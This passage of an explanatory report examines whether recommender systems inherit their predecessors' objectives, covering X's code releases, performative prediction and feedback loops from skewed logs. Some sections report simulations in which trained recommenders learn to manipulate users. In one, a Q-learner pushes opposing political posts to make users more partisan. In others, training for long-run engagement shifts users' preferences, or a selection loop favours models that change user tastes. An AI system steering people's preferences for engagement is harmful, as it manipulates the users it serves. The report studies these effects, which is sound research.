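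The experiments provide limited evidence about inherited objectives because the researchers switched off only retrieval routes and, in one version, the rule that sets how many items each route may contribute. They did not test the ranker. Between 89.80% and 97.56% of the absent items remained absent under every configuration, so their absence must be due to something the researchers did not vary, such as the ranker or the lack of a route that would find them.

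They also measured places in the top ten rather than clicks. Replaying a pipeline can show what it would have displayed, but working out what users would have clicked takes a live experiment or a statistical estimate. The number of configurations also doubles with every added part, so nine parts give 512 and twenty give more than a million. A platform would have to choose a few swaps, probably starting with the parts that its engineers built or tuned for the old target.

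### What X has disclosed

To find where an objective sits in a real pipeline, an outsider would ideally have the ranking formula, its weights, the trained prediction models and the rules for selecting candidates. X has released different combinations of these at different times.

When Twitter published its code in 2023, the documentation included the ranking weights. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's CSMaP, noted that key parameters, feature sets, model weights and the data were missing. Social Media Today quoted the company as saying that it would not release training data or model weights for the time being. Readers could therefore see how much a predicted reply counted but could not calculate the prediction for any post.

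The published weights soon changed. CSMaP relayed an early reading in which a reply was worth 27 retweets. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reports that Twitter then replaced the list with one that gave a reply 13.5, a retweet 1 and a click on the author's profile 12. If both accounts are correct, Twitter halved the value of a reply relative to a retweet, and someone tracking only new versions of the model would have missed the change.

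The January 2026 release was nearly the opposite. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that the new system processes the viewer's recent activity with a transformer, a type of neural network suited to sequences, adapted from the language model Grok-1. X says that it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most hand-written rules from the system. But the score is still a weighted sum of predicted actions, and the documentation does not give the weights. An update in May added a small trained model and a script that runs retrieval and ranking from start to finish. Outsiders could now produce predictions from a miniature version of the model, but they still lacked the official weights for combining them.

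X supplied those values on August 13, 2026. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which reproduces a TechCrunch report, says the release made the published code 10 to 15 times larger and included filters and details of the model's configuration. X told reporters that outside researchers had trained and run its scoring model independently, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules. According to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, the company said spammers could use them to get around the rules.

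| Release | Published | Missing or withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Code for much of the pipeline, ranking weights | Model weights, training data, some features and parameters |
| January 2026 | Code for the transformer-based system, form of the score | Values of the ranking weights |
| May 2026 | Small trained model, script for retrieval and ranking | Values of the ranking weights |
| August 2026 | Ranking weights, filters, model configuration | Grok systems that predict rule violations |

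Between 2023 and 2026, X replaced its prediction model but kept a formula that rewards predicted engagement. A like counts 0.5 in both lists. The value of a reply fell from 27 times that of a like to 10 times, though the new model's predictions may have offset some of that drop. The general aim of engagement looks inherited, judging by the formula rather than by similarities between the feeds.

All of this assumes that X runs the code it publishes. Several Slashdot commenters doubted this, reasonably, because a company can load different values on its servers without changing the public code. Bekavac and Mayer found that the real weights in the 2025 version came from outside the public code. Audits of the feed itself, described in a later section, can partly check what X runs.

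### Designs without a separate formula

Some recommenders do not predict actions and then weigh them. Engineers train the policy itself, meaning the probabilities $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ of showing each item, to earn as much reward as possible. Minmin Chen and colleagues described such a system for YouTube in 2019. The expected reward in situation $s$ is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, R(s,a)$$

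where $R(s,a)$ is the average reward for showing item $a$.

In the example of the joke and the question, if the reward is 1 for a like and 20 for a reply, the average rewards are 0.30 and 0.64, the same as the scores in the earlier table. If the policy shows the question with probability $q$ and the joke otherwise, it earns an average of $0.64q + 0.30(1-q)$, which is highest when $q$ is 1. A fully trained policy will therefore give the question a probability close to 1, although users like it only 4% of the time and reply 3% of the time. Training has adjusted this probability to increase the reward, so it is no longer an estimate of anything a user will do.

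In this design, the model does have a preference, because engineers apply the weights of 1 and 20 during training and the finished model contains their effect. If the owner decides that a reply should count only 1, editing the reward will not change the feed until engineers retrain the policy. They can use old logs for this if the logs record likes and replies separately. The average rewards then become 0.11 for the joke and 0.07 for the question, and the new policy learns to show the joke. Logs that record only the combined reward would not work.

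Designs can also be mixed. The 2026 work on session-level optimisation, described earlier, trains a policy only for candidate selection, so another stage can still rank what the policy retrieves. An owner who changed only the later ranking formula would have the same problem as the platform whose candidate selection discarded the correction.

End-to-end generative recommenders, such as the one called OneRec that the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou introduced in 2025, use a single model for work that other platforms divide between retrieval and ranking. The model takes in a user's history and generates recommendations, so there may be no list of predicted actions to inspect and no separate formula to edit. If engineers train the model to continue a user's history with videos that people watched to the end, their choice of examples sets the objective. If they then adjust the model to earn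 a reward, the definition of the reward also helps set it.

"We retrained the model" therefore tells us different things about different systems:

| Design | What retraining renews | What stays the same unless someone changes it separately |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction models and a formula | Estimates of how users will act | Ranking weights, list of predicted actions, candidate selection, later rules |
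| Policy trained on reward | Choice of items | Definition of the reward, any stages before or after the policy |
| End-to-end generative model | Most of the selection and ranking | Choice of training examples, any reward, outside filters |

In the first design, retraining is weak evidence of a new objective, because the old objective is most likely in a part of the system that the retraining did not change. In the other two designs, a new objective requires retraining, since no one can change the finished model's target by editing a weight. Retraining does not guarantee a new objective, however, because engineers may have trained the new model on the same reward as the old one.

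Swapping components also reveals less about a generative model. Engineers can replace the whole model, or a filter outside it, but they cannot replace only the part that makes it favour clicks. They can instead train two versions that differ in one ingredient, for example using different rewards but the same logs and starting weights. This costs far more than editing a formula, and a platform may be able to afford only a few such comparisons for a very large model.

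## Prediction models that influence what they predict

Training rewards a prediction model only for accuracy, which is the main reason for thinking that it has no objective of its own. But a deployed model can become more accurate either because engineers improve it or because the people it predicts become more predictable. Suppose Ana clicks on about half of the bread videos that the cooking app shows her, so her clicks are hard to predict. A few months of bread videos might lead her to click on nearly all of them, and even a crude model would then predict her clicks well.

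What a recommender shows may change people's tastes, and therefore the clicks on which engineers later train and judge it. A recommender in use can therefore become more accurate by making users easier to predict, which a model trained once on old logs cannot do because its predictions don't alter those logs. If some kinds of training favour models that influence users in this way, a successor's prediction model could have an objective of its own even after a new owner has replaced the ranking formula.

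### Stable and optimal models

A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two examples. A recommender that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. When a traffic service forecasts a clear road, drivers switch to that road and make the forecast wrong.

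Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) built this into the mathematics of machine learning in an earlier paper, *Performative Prediction*. In their framework, $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that results from deploying model $\theta$, and $\text{Risk}(\theta, D)$ is the model's average loss on data from $D$. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model does better on the data it has produced:

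$$\theta_S \in \arg\min_\theta \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta_S))$$

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better once each had produced its own data:

$$\theta_O \in \arg\min_\theta \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta))$$

Suppose the cooking app's model is a single number $\theta$, the predicted chance that a user clicks on bread. When the prediction is higher, the app shows more bread and users come to like bread more, so their click rate settles at $0.3 + 0.5\theta$. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for a click, 0 for none). All the numbers are invented.

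| Model | Prediction | Resulting click rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Optimal | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

The stable model describes its users correctly. The optimal model overestimates its users' interest but has the lower error because they click more consistently.

Ordinary retraining leads to the stable model. If the app starts with a prediction of 1.0, 80% of users click, so retraining lowers the prediction to 0.8. On the existing logs, this cuts the error from 0.20 to 0.16. But once deployed, the new model shows less bread, the click rate falls to 0.7, and the error rises to 0.22. Further rounds give predictions of 0.7, 0.65 and so on, halving the distance to 0.6 each time.

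Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. The constant $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and $\beta$ measures how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change. In the bread example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2, so $\gamma/\beta$ is 1 and the condition holds.

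Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, which means fitting current data better, from *steering*, which means moving the data to where prediction is easier. If $\phi$ is the model now in use, the loss of a new model $\theta$ after deployment splits into two parts:

$$\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) = \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))\big]$$

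For the first retraining of the bread model, this is 0.22 = 0.16 + 0.06. Retraining minimises only the first term, and in this case the second raised the total. That supports the view that a mere predictor has no objective concerning its users. The predictor changes them, but training does not favour the changes that would make them easier to predict.

Checking whether predictions come true will not reveal how much a model influences its users. If the click rate were $0.2 + 0.6\theta$, where $\theta$ is the predicted rate, the stable prediction would be 0.5. Half of users would click, as predicted, yet the expected squared error would be 0.25, the largest that any prediction could produce. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that this can happen even to predictors that pass a much stricter calibration test.

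### Adding an outer selection loop

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested what happens when a second process selects among models. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in the data caused by an algorithm's own behaviour. An incentive to cause such a shift is "hidden" if the algorithm could score better by causing one but does not learn to.

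The simulated news site has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, a small neural network chooses an article for the top position, and the user clicks on something according to their interests. Users of that type then become more interested in the top article's topic, and they visit more or less often depending on how much the article interested them. The network is trained only to predict clicks.

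The researchers ran 20 networks at once, each with its own copy of the users. In one condition, the networks continued training. In the other, an outer loop called population-based training also replaced the least accurate fifth of the networks with copies of the most accurate fifth every ten steps. Both conditions used the same loss.

Over 20 runs, the outer loop made accuracy rise faster. Users' interests and the mix of user types also changed faster, and interests drifted further overall. More accurate networks might change users more even without an outer loop, so the researchers also compared networks at equal accuracy. Networks with the outer loop caused less drift than the others below about 60% accuracy and more drift above it.

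The researchers wrote the drift into the simulation themselves, and their finding is that selection increased it without any change to the loss. The increase depended on starting with roughly equal numbers of each user type and on the mix of users changing faster than their interests. The researchers call the simulation "an extremely crude representation of reality".

They also tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates the networks through the copies of the site. If a network makes its users easier to predict, the next network gets the benefit. Context swapping worked well in a simpler test, in which a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable at the next step. Programs trained without an outer loop almost never exploited this. Large populations trained with an outer loop often did, and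 context swapping reduced how often they did so almost to the level of ordinary training.

On the news site, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift. Krueger and colleagues think the technique was unsuitable there because the copies of the site diverge, so the best behaviour for one audience may be wrong for the next.

### Keeping the best model

A platform can create an outer loop without meaning to. Suppose the cooking app is running the model that predicts 0.6 for bread, and its engineers compare it with two alternatives. Users respond as in the first bread example.

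| Prediction | Error on existing logs | Error on users the model has served |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

On the existing logs, 0.6 is the most accurate prediction because all three models are tested on the same users. In a live test, each model is tested on users it has influenced, and 0.7 is the most accurate. If the engineers keep the most accurate prediction, test slightly higher and lower ones, and repeat, they will end up at 1.0, having selected for changing people's tastes even though their only criterion was accuracy.

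Retraining between tests pulls the prediction back towards 0.6, so the result depends on how often the engineers select. In the simple tests by Krueger and colleagues, frequent selection and large populations made exploitation more common. A platform that retrains daily but compares a few candidates each quarter has a much weaker loop. The live tests must also last long enough for users to change, so a one-week trial cannot reward a shift in taste that takes months.

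Platforms often choose models by engagement instead of accuracy, and this can bring back the old target. Suppose again that the click rate is $0.2 + 0.6\theta$. Predictions of 0 and 1 then have the same error, 0.20, but 20% of users click after a prediction of 0 and 80% after a prediction of 1. Accuracy gives no reason to choose between them, so selecting for clicks favours 1 and builds a preference for clicks into a model whose loss rewards only accuracy. LinkedIn made one selection of this kind when it decided to judge its rewritten ranker by time spent. A single selection has little effect on a model's weights, but a long series could have more.

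Whether a successor inherits such a preference depends partly on its starting weights. Continued training passes the selected weights on. Training from scratch discards them. On logs from the model that predicts 1.0, a fresh model would learn 0.8, and later rounds would bring it closer to 0.6. But engineers may also have selected the model's architecture and input features in live tests, and these can survive a fresh start. (Users whom the predecessor has already changed are a separate problem.)

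### Training for long-run reward

Reinforcement learning can reward a system for later clicks as well as the next one, so the system can learn to influence users without any outer loop, as two simulations show.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that recommends 30 posts to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing posts and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Posts from the opposing side make users more partisan, raising their chance of clicking on their own side's posts up to a maximum of 75%.

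Showing this user only left-wing posts would earn about 12 clicks. If eight right-wing posts were enough to reach the 75% limit (eight is an invented figure), showing those first and then 22 left-wing posts would earn about 17. The researchers trained a standard algorithm, Q-learning, on five types of user and tested it on each for 10,000 rounds of 30 recommendations. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of a round finding out their preferences, the second quarter showing them mostly right-wing posts, and the rest showing them left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users and used neither sequence with centrists.

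A simple alternative recommended at random for ten steps, then stuck with the most successful source, and earned similar rewards. Tampering gained the algorithm little in this simulation, yet the algorithm learned to tamper each time the researchers retrained it. The researchers define a system as exploiting user tampering if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations did not affect users' preferences. This definition resembles Kenton and colleagues' test for agents, and it distinguishes systems that just change users from systems that training has shaped to change them.

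*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares training for immediate engagement with training for long-run engagement. Its simulated users have preferences that vary along one dimension. Users whose preferences fall in two regions of that dimension choose less randomly, which lets a recommender get more engagement from them. The paper measures engagement, then evaluates the same items by the preferences users started with and by those they would have developed with random recommendations.

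| Training | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-run, all three measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The sums differ slightly from the rounded entries. Training for long-run engagement increased it by 31%, but users came to choose items that had almost no value by their original preferences. Training on all three measures largely prevented this but reduced engagement somewhat. The system trained for immediate engagement shifted preferences in the same direction, though much less.

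In both studies, the researchers specified how recommendations would change the simulated users. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which the incentive to shift preferences would lead reinforcement learning to do so, and that real settings may differ. The simulations show what training can produce if users respond in these ways, but they can't be used to estimate how often real users do.

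### Do recommenders make people more predictable?

In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a bolder claim about algorithms that maximise clicks: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" (quoted in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum). Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so an algorithm could get more clicks by making users more extreme. Carroll and colleagues' simulation includes a similar advantage for predictable users, and the system they trained for long-run engagement exploited it.

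The main objection is that many deployed models learn only from the immediate response to each item. If an angry post makes Ana easier to predict next month, the loss for today's display does not include that benefit. Training may still favour angry posts because people click on them at once, and those posts may radicalise some readers, but training would favour them just as much if they changed nobody's views.

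This objection is strong, but training on immediate rewards is not a complete safeguard. Krueger and colleagues gave a Q-learning program a game in which one move, "cooperate", loses half a point now but gains a full point in the next round. The program counted only the current round's reward, yet in 10 of 30 runs it cooperated most of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, it tended to cooperate in rounds when it was also receiving the point from its previous cooperation, and so it overestimated the move's value. This happened only from a particular starting point the researchers had set up. A click model could make a similar mistake by attributing a click to today's bread video when months of earlier bread videos had made that click likely.

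X's 2026 model predicts viewers' actions on individual posts, and LinkedIn trains its 2026 ranker on members' responses to what it displays. The objection therefore seems to apply to both models, leaving aside how the companies choose between versions. It applies less well where platforms use reinforcement learning to optimise over longer periods, which Carroll and colleagues described in 2022 as a growing trend. The 2026 work on session-level optimisation applies reinforcement learning to candidate selection.

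Evidence about the effects on users is harder to interpret. *From filter bubbles echo chambers and rabbit holes to feedback loops* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) describes the evidence for filter bubbles, echo chambers and rabbit holes as mixed, with conclusions that depend on how each paper defines them. Milli and colleagues' 2025 finding that Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified hostile partisan posts is compatible with Russell's claim, but ranking for immediate engagement would explain it equally well. To support Russell, a study would have to show both that users became easier to predict and that training favoured the system partly for that reason.

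A platform's potential gain from steering its users also depends on how far it can move them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *performative power*, which they define as the largest average change in users the platform could cause by changing its algorithm. A platform with no performative power can only adapt to users as they are. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and two competing platforms that are perfect substitutes have none.

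### Which successors could have an objective of their own

The argument that a successor's prediction model has no objective of its own largely holds if engineers train the model on users' immediate responses and choose it for its accuracy on existing logs. The model may change its users considerably, but its training does not generally reward it for making them easier to predict later.

The model could acquire an objective if engineers repeatedly compared candidate models by their results on the users each had served, ran these tests long enough for the users to change, and built the next model from the winner. The objective would be the measure they used to choose the winner. With reinforcement learning, a single training run could be enough if the reward covered many recommendations to the same user. A new owner who wants to remove an old target should therefore check what the loss rewards,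 how the platform chose its past models, and whether those models' weights are still in use.

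## How skewed logs make a successor copy its predecessor

A new owner could replace the predecessor's loss, ranking formula and model weights and still get a feed much like the old one, because the new model has to learn from logs of what the predecessor showed users. How much the successor copies its predecessor depends largely on how engineers treat the items that users never saw.

### Counting unshown items as rejections

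Suppose an app shows one of two videos, A or B, on each request. The predecessor's logs cover 1,000 requests from similar users. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 900 | 100 |
| Clicks | 90 | 20 |
| Clicks per request | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Clicks per showing | 0.10 | 0.20 |

To train a click model, engineers need examples of both clicked and unclicked items. *DPR* notes that researchers have often taken the shortcut of treating every unclicked item as a negative example, even if the user never saw it. Each request to the app then supplies one example for A and one for B. Video B gets 20 positive examples, 80 negative ones from users who saw it and did not click, and 900 more negatives from users who saw A instead. With the cross-entropy loss described earlier, the model does best by predicting each video's average label, which is 0.02 for B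 and 0.09 for A, so the successor picks A.

If the successor always shows A, it will get 100 clicks per 1,000 requests. The predecessor got 110, and a click-maximiser would get 200 by always showing B. The successor does worse on the old target because it has copied its predecessor's behaviour.

This happens because a click requires both that the app shows the item and that the user responds to it:

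$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{shown}) \times P(\text{click} \mid \text{shown})$$

The engineers wanted the second factor, which measures the item's appeal. The first factor is the propensity, which comes from the logging policy. A model that learns the product has therefore learned part of the logging policy. Taking logarithms, as *DPR* does, turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln P(\text{click}) = \ln P(\text{shown}) + \ln P(\text{click} \mid \text{shown})$$

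The predecessor showed A nine times as often as B, which gives A an advantage of $\ln 9$, or about 2.20. This outweighs the advantage of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, that B gets from being twice as appealing. With these click rates, the model will prefer A whenever the predecessor showed A on more than two-thirds of requests. *DPR* shows that the same exposure term affects a popular family of losses that train a model to score the items a user interacted with above other items.

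Testing the successor on logs held back from training would not reveal the mistake. Of the 110 logged clicks, 90 were on A, so a model that ranks A first matches 82% of them and a model that ranks B first matches 18%. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) makes the general point that such tests favour recommenders similar to the one that produced the logs.

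The mistake can also become permanent. If the successor shows only A, its own logs will contain no clicks on B. The next model trained this way will predict 0.10 for A and zero for B, and so will every model after it.

### When skewed logs do no harm

Engineers can avoid this problem by training only on items the platform displayed, as Pinterest and LinkedIn do. The model estimates the chance of a click given that the user saw the item. It predicts 0.10 for A and 0.20 for B, and picks B. The predecessor's habit now affects only the precision of the estimates. The standard error, a measure of how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth, is about 0.01 for A and 0.04 for B, and more traffic would reduce both.

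*Three Methods for Training on Bandit Feedback* (Mykhaylov, Rohde and colleagues, 2019) sets out the theory behind this. If a model is flexible enough to match users' responses to every item, changing how often each item appears in the logs gives no reason to adjust the model's predictions. In the example, another 10,000 displays of A would give us more information about A but none about B.

They also ran simulations of a shop with ten products. One logging policy favoured the products each user had viewed most, and the other favoured the rest. Reweighting a click model to undo the skew gave poor results under both policies. Without reweighting, a Bayesian click model, which combines the logs with prior assumptions about click rates, did best in most tests. But it was very sensitive to those assumptions, and did worse than every other method when they were badly chosen. These results support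 the view that skewed logs alone need not produce a bad successor, at least when there are few products.

*A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) defines a model as resistant to exposure bias if the distribution of displays does not affect the ranking it would reach with unlimited data. In the A and B example, the model trained only on displays meets this condition, but the model that counts unshown items as rejections does not, because it would have ranked B first if the predecessor had shown each video 500 times.

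### How training on displays can still go wrong

#### Limited capacity

A model that cannot fit every item has to make errors somewhere, and it can usually reduce its total loss by fitting the most common items well. Suppose the app predicts clicks from a video's length using a straight line, and its logs contain these invented figures:

| Length | Times shown | Clicks | True click rate | Line fitted to the logs | Line fitted with equal weight per video |
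|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 480 | 48 | 0.10 | 0.088 | 0.067 |
| 2 minutes | 480 | 24 | 0.05 | 0.074 | 0.117 |
| 3 minutes | 40 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.059 | 0.167 |

The line fitted to the logs slopes downwards because the two shorter videos supply 96% of the data. It ranks the longest video last, even though that video is the best, so the successor will keep showing short videos. A line fitted with equal weight on each video fits the shorter two worse but ranks the longest first. A curve could pass through all three points, and the skew would then do no harm.

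Large neural networks are much more flexible than a straight line, but they use the same parameters for millions of items, so fitting the common items may still make them less accurate on the rare ones.

#### Missing support

If the predecessor never showed an item, even a highly flexible model has to guess that item's appeal from other items. Such gaps are common. One of the logging policies that Mykhaylov and colleagues simulated shows products in proportion to a user's past views, which they consider standard behaviour for a recommender. A user who has viewed three products 3, 1 and 0 times sees the first with a probability of 75%, the second with a probability of 25%, and the third never.

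A successor can rank items too low when it has little data about them. When Pinterest expanded abroad, its users had engaged much less with pins in local languages than with English ones. Liu and colleagues report that the models therefore ranked local pins lower, even when the candidate selection stage had found some. After several changes, mostly to candidate selection, the share of displayed pins that were local rose from 9% to 54%.

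Skewed logs can also make a ranker overestimate clicks in categories that are unfamiliar to a user. Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *From Waste to Discovery*, examined the video feed of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, where the ranker trains mostly on displayed items. In categories that a user had not recently seen, the ranker predicted 14.7% more clicks than the items received, compared with 4.2% more in familiar categories. They explain that when the ranker has no information about a user's interest in a category, it uses the average for people who engage with that category, which is too high for someone who never chose it.

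New categories nevertheless made up only 6.2% of what users saw. Adding random items from new categories to the candidates barely changed the number of categories that users discovered (+0.12%, not statistically significant). Instead adding items that the ranker had scored highly during the previous 30 days but never displayed raised that number by 3.47%. The ranker was not retrained in these tests, so they do not show what it would learn from random displays. They do suggest that missing support makes predictions unreliable rather than just making a successor conservative.

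#### Unrecorded causes

The predecessor may have used information that the logs omit. Suppose it showed B only to readers of a baking newsletter, who make up 10% of users and click on B 20% of the time. Other users would click on it 5% of the time. If the logs do not record who reads the newsletter, the successor will predict a 20% click rate for everyone. But showing B on all 1,000 requests would earn 65 clicks, fewer than the 100 from always showing A.

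Here the gap in the logs makes the successor drop a sensible behaviour. If the predecessor had used hidden information to choose A's viewers instead, A would look better than it is, and the successor would show it too often. More data would not help in either case, because the predecessor showed the items to unrepresentative users.

Chaney and colleagues describe the general problem as confounding, meaning that a common cause makes two things vary together. Users' preferences influence both what the system recommends and what users choose, so it is hard to tell how much a recommendation affected the choice. They advise platforms to record information about the deployed recommender alongside users' behaviour.

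#### Position and neighbouring items

Users do not always look at every item they are shown. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) uses a standard model in which a click occurs only if the user both examines an item and finds it relevant. Suppose two videos each have a 10% chance of being clicked by a user who examines them. If everyone examines the top position and half of users examine the second, the logged click rates will be 10% and 5%. A successor trained on these rates will put the same video on top again.

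Pinterest addressed this by dividing each pin's clicks by the number expected for the positions it had occupied. If the usual rates were 10% and 5%, both videos would score 1. But a platform puts its best items at the top, so the usual rate for a position reflects the quality of those items as well as the attention the position attracts. Dividing by that rate can therefore remove some of an item's own appeal along with the effect of its position.

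How often users click an item also depends on the items shown beside it. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* notes that bias can arise when a platform tends to show certain items next to popular or unpopular alternatives. A good video that the predecessor always placed beside a hit might get few clicks for that reason alone.

#### Inputs that summarise old displays

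A successor can also take in its predecessor's choices through its inputs. *Representation Curriculum* (2026) distinguishes inputs that are available regardless of past displays, such as a product's price, from historical ones, such as its past transactions or estimated click rate. The historical inputs depend on what the platform showed. If a model uses total past clicks as an input, that input is 90 for A and 20 for B, even if the training examples include only displayed items.

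Pinterest went further and put pins with the best records back into the results when the newer stages left them out. Liu and colleagues warn that this rule could keep a pin in circulation indefinitely, even after the candidate selection stage stopped finding it. The rule can therefore preserve old recommendations even if no model learns to reproduce them.

### Pinterest's "previous-model bias"

The best-known account of this problem on a real platform also comes from Liu and colleagues. Pinterest's first ranker learned from logs made before the platform had any ranking model, and it made users over 30% more likely to save and click on recommended pins.

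The later logs mostly covered pins that this ranker had ranked high. When the team trained a new model with the same features on the latest logs, it could not beat the one already in use. Liu and colleagues suspected a mismatch between training and use. The new model had learned from pins that the old ranker had ranked high, but it had to rank all the candidates, including many that the old ranker would have placed too low for anyone to see.

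To fix this, the team introduced the small share of randomised traffic mentioned earlier, which showed pins from all the candidate sources in random order. Each user saw these results on only a few requests because their quality was lower. Models trained on this data outperformed those trained on the ordinary logs, despite having far fewer examples. The paper does not give the share of traffic or the size of the improvement.

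The team had a similar problem when it added new sources of candidates. The existing ranker had not trained on pins from these sources, so adding them could make the recommendations worse. The team therefore included the new pins in the training data for some time before testing a newly trained ranker.

The episode is good evidence that the data can limit a successor even when its target is sound. The team got better models by changing how it collected the data, while keeping engagement as the target.

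Liu and colleagues' result is weaker evidence of copying, because they report that the new model failed to beat the old one but not how similar the two models' recommendations were. A mismatch between training and use could make a model worse without making it more like its predecessor. The random displays also changed several things at once, including widening the range of pins that could be shown and removing the link between a pin's quality and its position, so we can't tell which change produced the improvement. The feedback loop remains the team's hypothesis.

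### Simulating many rounds of retraining

Pinterest's account covers a few generations of models. Researchers have simulated many more, but some of these simulations assume part of the result.

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users whose tastes never change. At each step, ten new items appear and every user picks one item, based on their own taste and how high the recommender ranks it. They compared six recommenders, including one that ranks at random and an ideal one that knows everyone's tastes. In one version, they ran the simulation for 50 steps, trained each recommender once, and observed another 50 steps. In the other, they retrained after each of the last 90 of 100 steps. They repeated both versions with ten sets of random numbers.

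The researchers measured how alike users became by pairing each user with the most similar other user and calculating the share of items the two had in common. When the recommenders were trained only once, the pairs became slightly more alike than they would have been with ideal recommendations, then returned to the ideal level. When the recommenders were retrained repeatedly, all except the random one made users increasingly alike, with no matching gain in how much users benefited from what they chose. Users who benefited less tended to have become more like the users they were paired with.

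Users' tastes were fixed, so the recommenders cannot have produced this result by changing what people like. In a preliminary test, correcting the logs by weighting reduced the excess similarity and increased the benefit to users, which also suggests that the skewed data were responsible. However, the researchers measured similarity between users and did not measure similarity between a successor and its predecessor.

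In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues started with about a million real ratings that 6,040 people had given to 3,706 films. They trained three kinds of recommender, added some of the recommended films to users' records, and repeated this 20 times. The average popularity of the recommended films rose, and the recommenders covered less of the catalogue. Women, who made up 28% of the users, moved further from their original mix of genres than men did.

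The researchers also give a short derivation of the trend. If the data contain $D$ ratings and the platform adds $K$ ratings of films whose average popularity is higher by $\theta$, the average popularity in the data rises by

$$\frac{K\theta}{D+K}$$

The next recommender then starts from data skewed further towards popular films. This explains how the skew grows with each retraining, but it assumes that the recommended films are always more popular than those in the data behind them. The simulated users also accept films based only on their rank in the list. Real users would ignore some poor recommendations, which would probably weaken the effect.

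A feed can narrow for reasons other than skewed logs. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulated one user and 100 items, with five items shown at each of 5,000 steps. Clicking on or ignoring an item slightly changes the user's interest in it. In 30 runs, the researchers compared a random recommender with two that learn from clicks and two that have perfect information about the user.

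Every recommender except the random one soon narrowed to the same five items, the ones whose appeal grew most with exposure. The recommenders with perfect information changed the user's interests fastest. They did not need to learn from logs, so the narrowing cannot have come from copying skewed data. If a platform's feed narrows after several rounds of retraining, changes in its users' interests could be the reason.

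#### Does exposure pass from one model to the next?

*DPR* claims that it does, and offers a formula for how an item's share of exposure changes in each round:

$$O_t(i) = \frac{r_i\,O_{t-1}(i)}{\sum_j r_j\,O_{t-1}(j)}$$

Here $O_t(i)$ is the share of exposure that item $i$ receives in round $t$, and $r_i$ is its average relevance to users. The new share depends partly on the old one, so each model inherits some of the last model's pattern of exposure.

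However, the formula does not preserve the predecessor's habit for long in the case of A and B. With relevance of 0.10 for A and 0.20 for B, A's share of exposure falls from 90% to 82%, 69%, 53% and then 36% over four rounds. B overtakes A in the fourth round because each round doubles B's exposure relative to A's. The formula makes popular items more popular only if people like them more. A bad habit becomes permanent only if something else, such as a successor that always shows its top-scoring item, keeps evidence against it out of the logs.

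The paper offers only indirect evidence of inheritance. It compares how often items occur in two public datasets and finds that the counts are much more uneven where a recommender or users' own choices determined which items people saw. This shows that exposure shapes the logs, but not that a model trained on them passes the pattern on. In the paper's simulation of 200 users and 500 items, most methods produced almost no new interactions after round 30 of 50. But the simulated users chose at random from the top ten recommendations, so their tastes could not correct a bad list.

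Another experiment in the paper suggests that exposure can carry useful information. The researchers gradually mixed ratings of randomly chosen coats into a training set of ratings that shoppers had chosen to give. The model improved at first, then got worse as the mixture came closer to random exposure. The researchers suggest that greater exposure sometimes reflects a real trend, such as a change in fashion.

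### Live tests at YouTube Music

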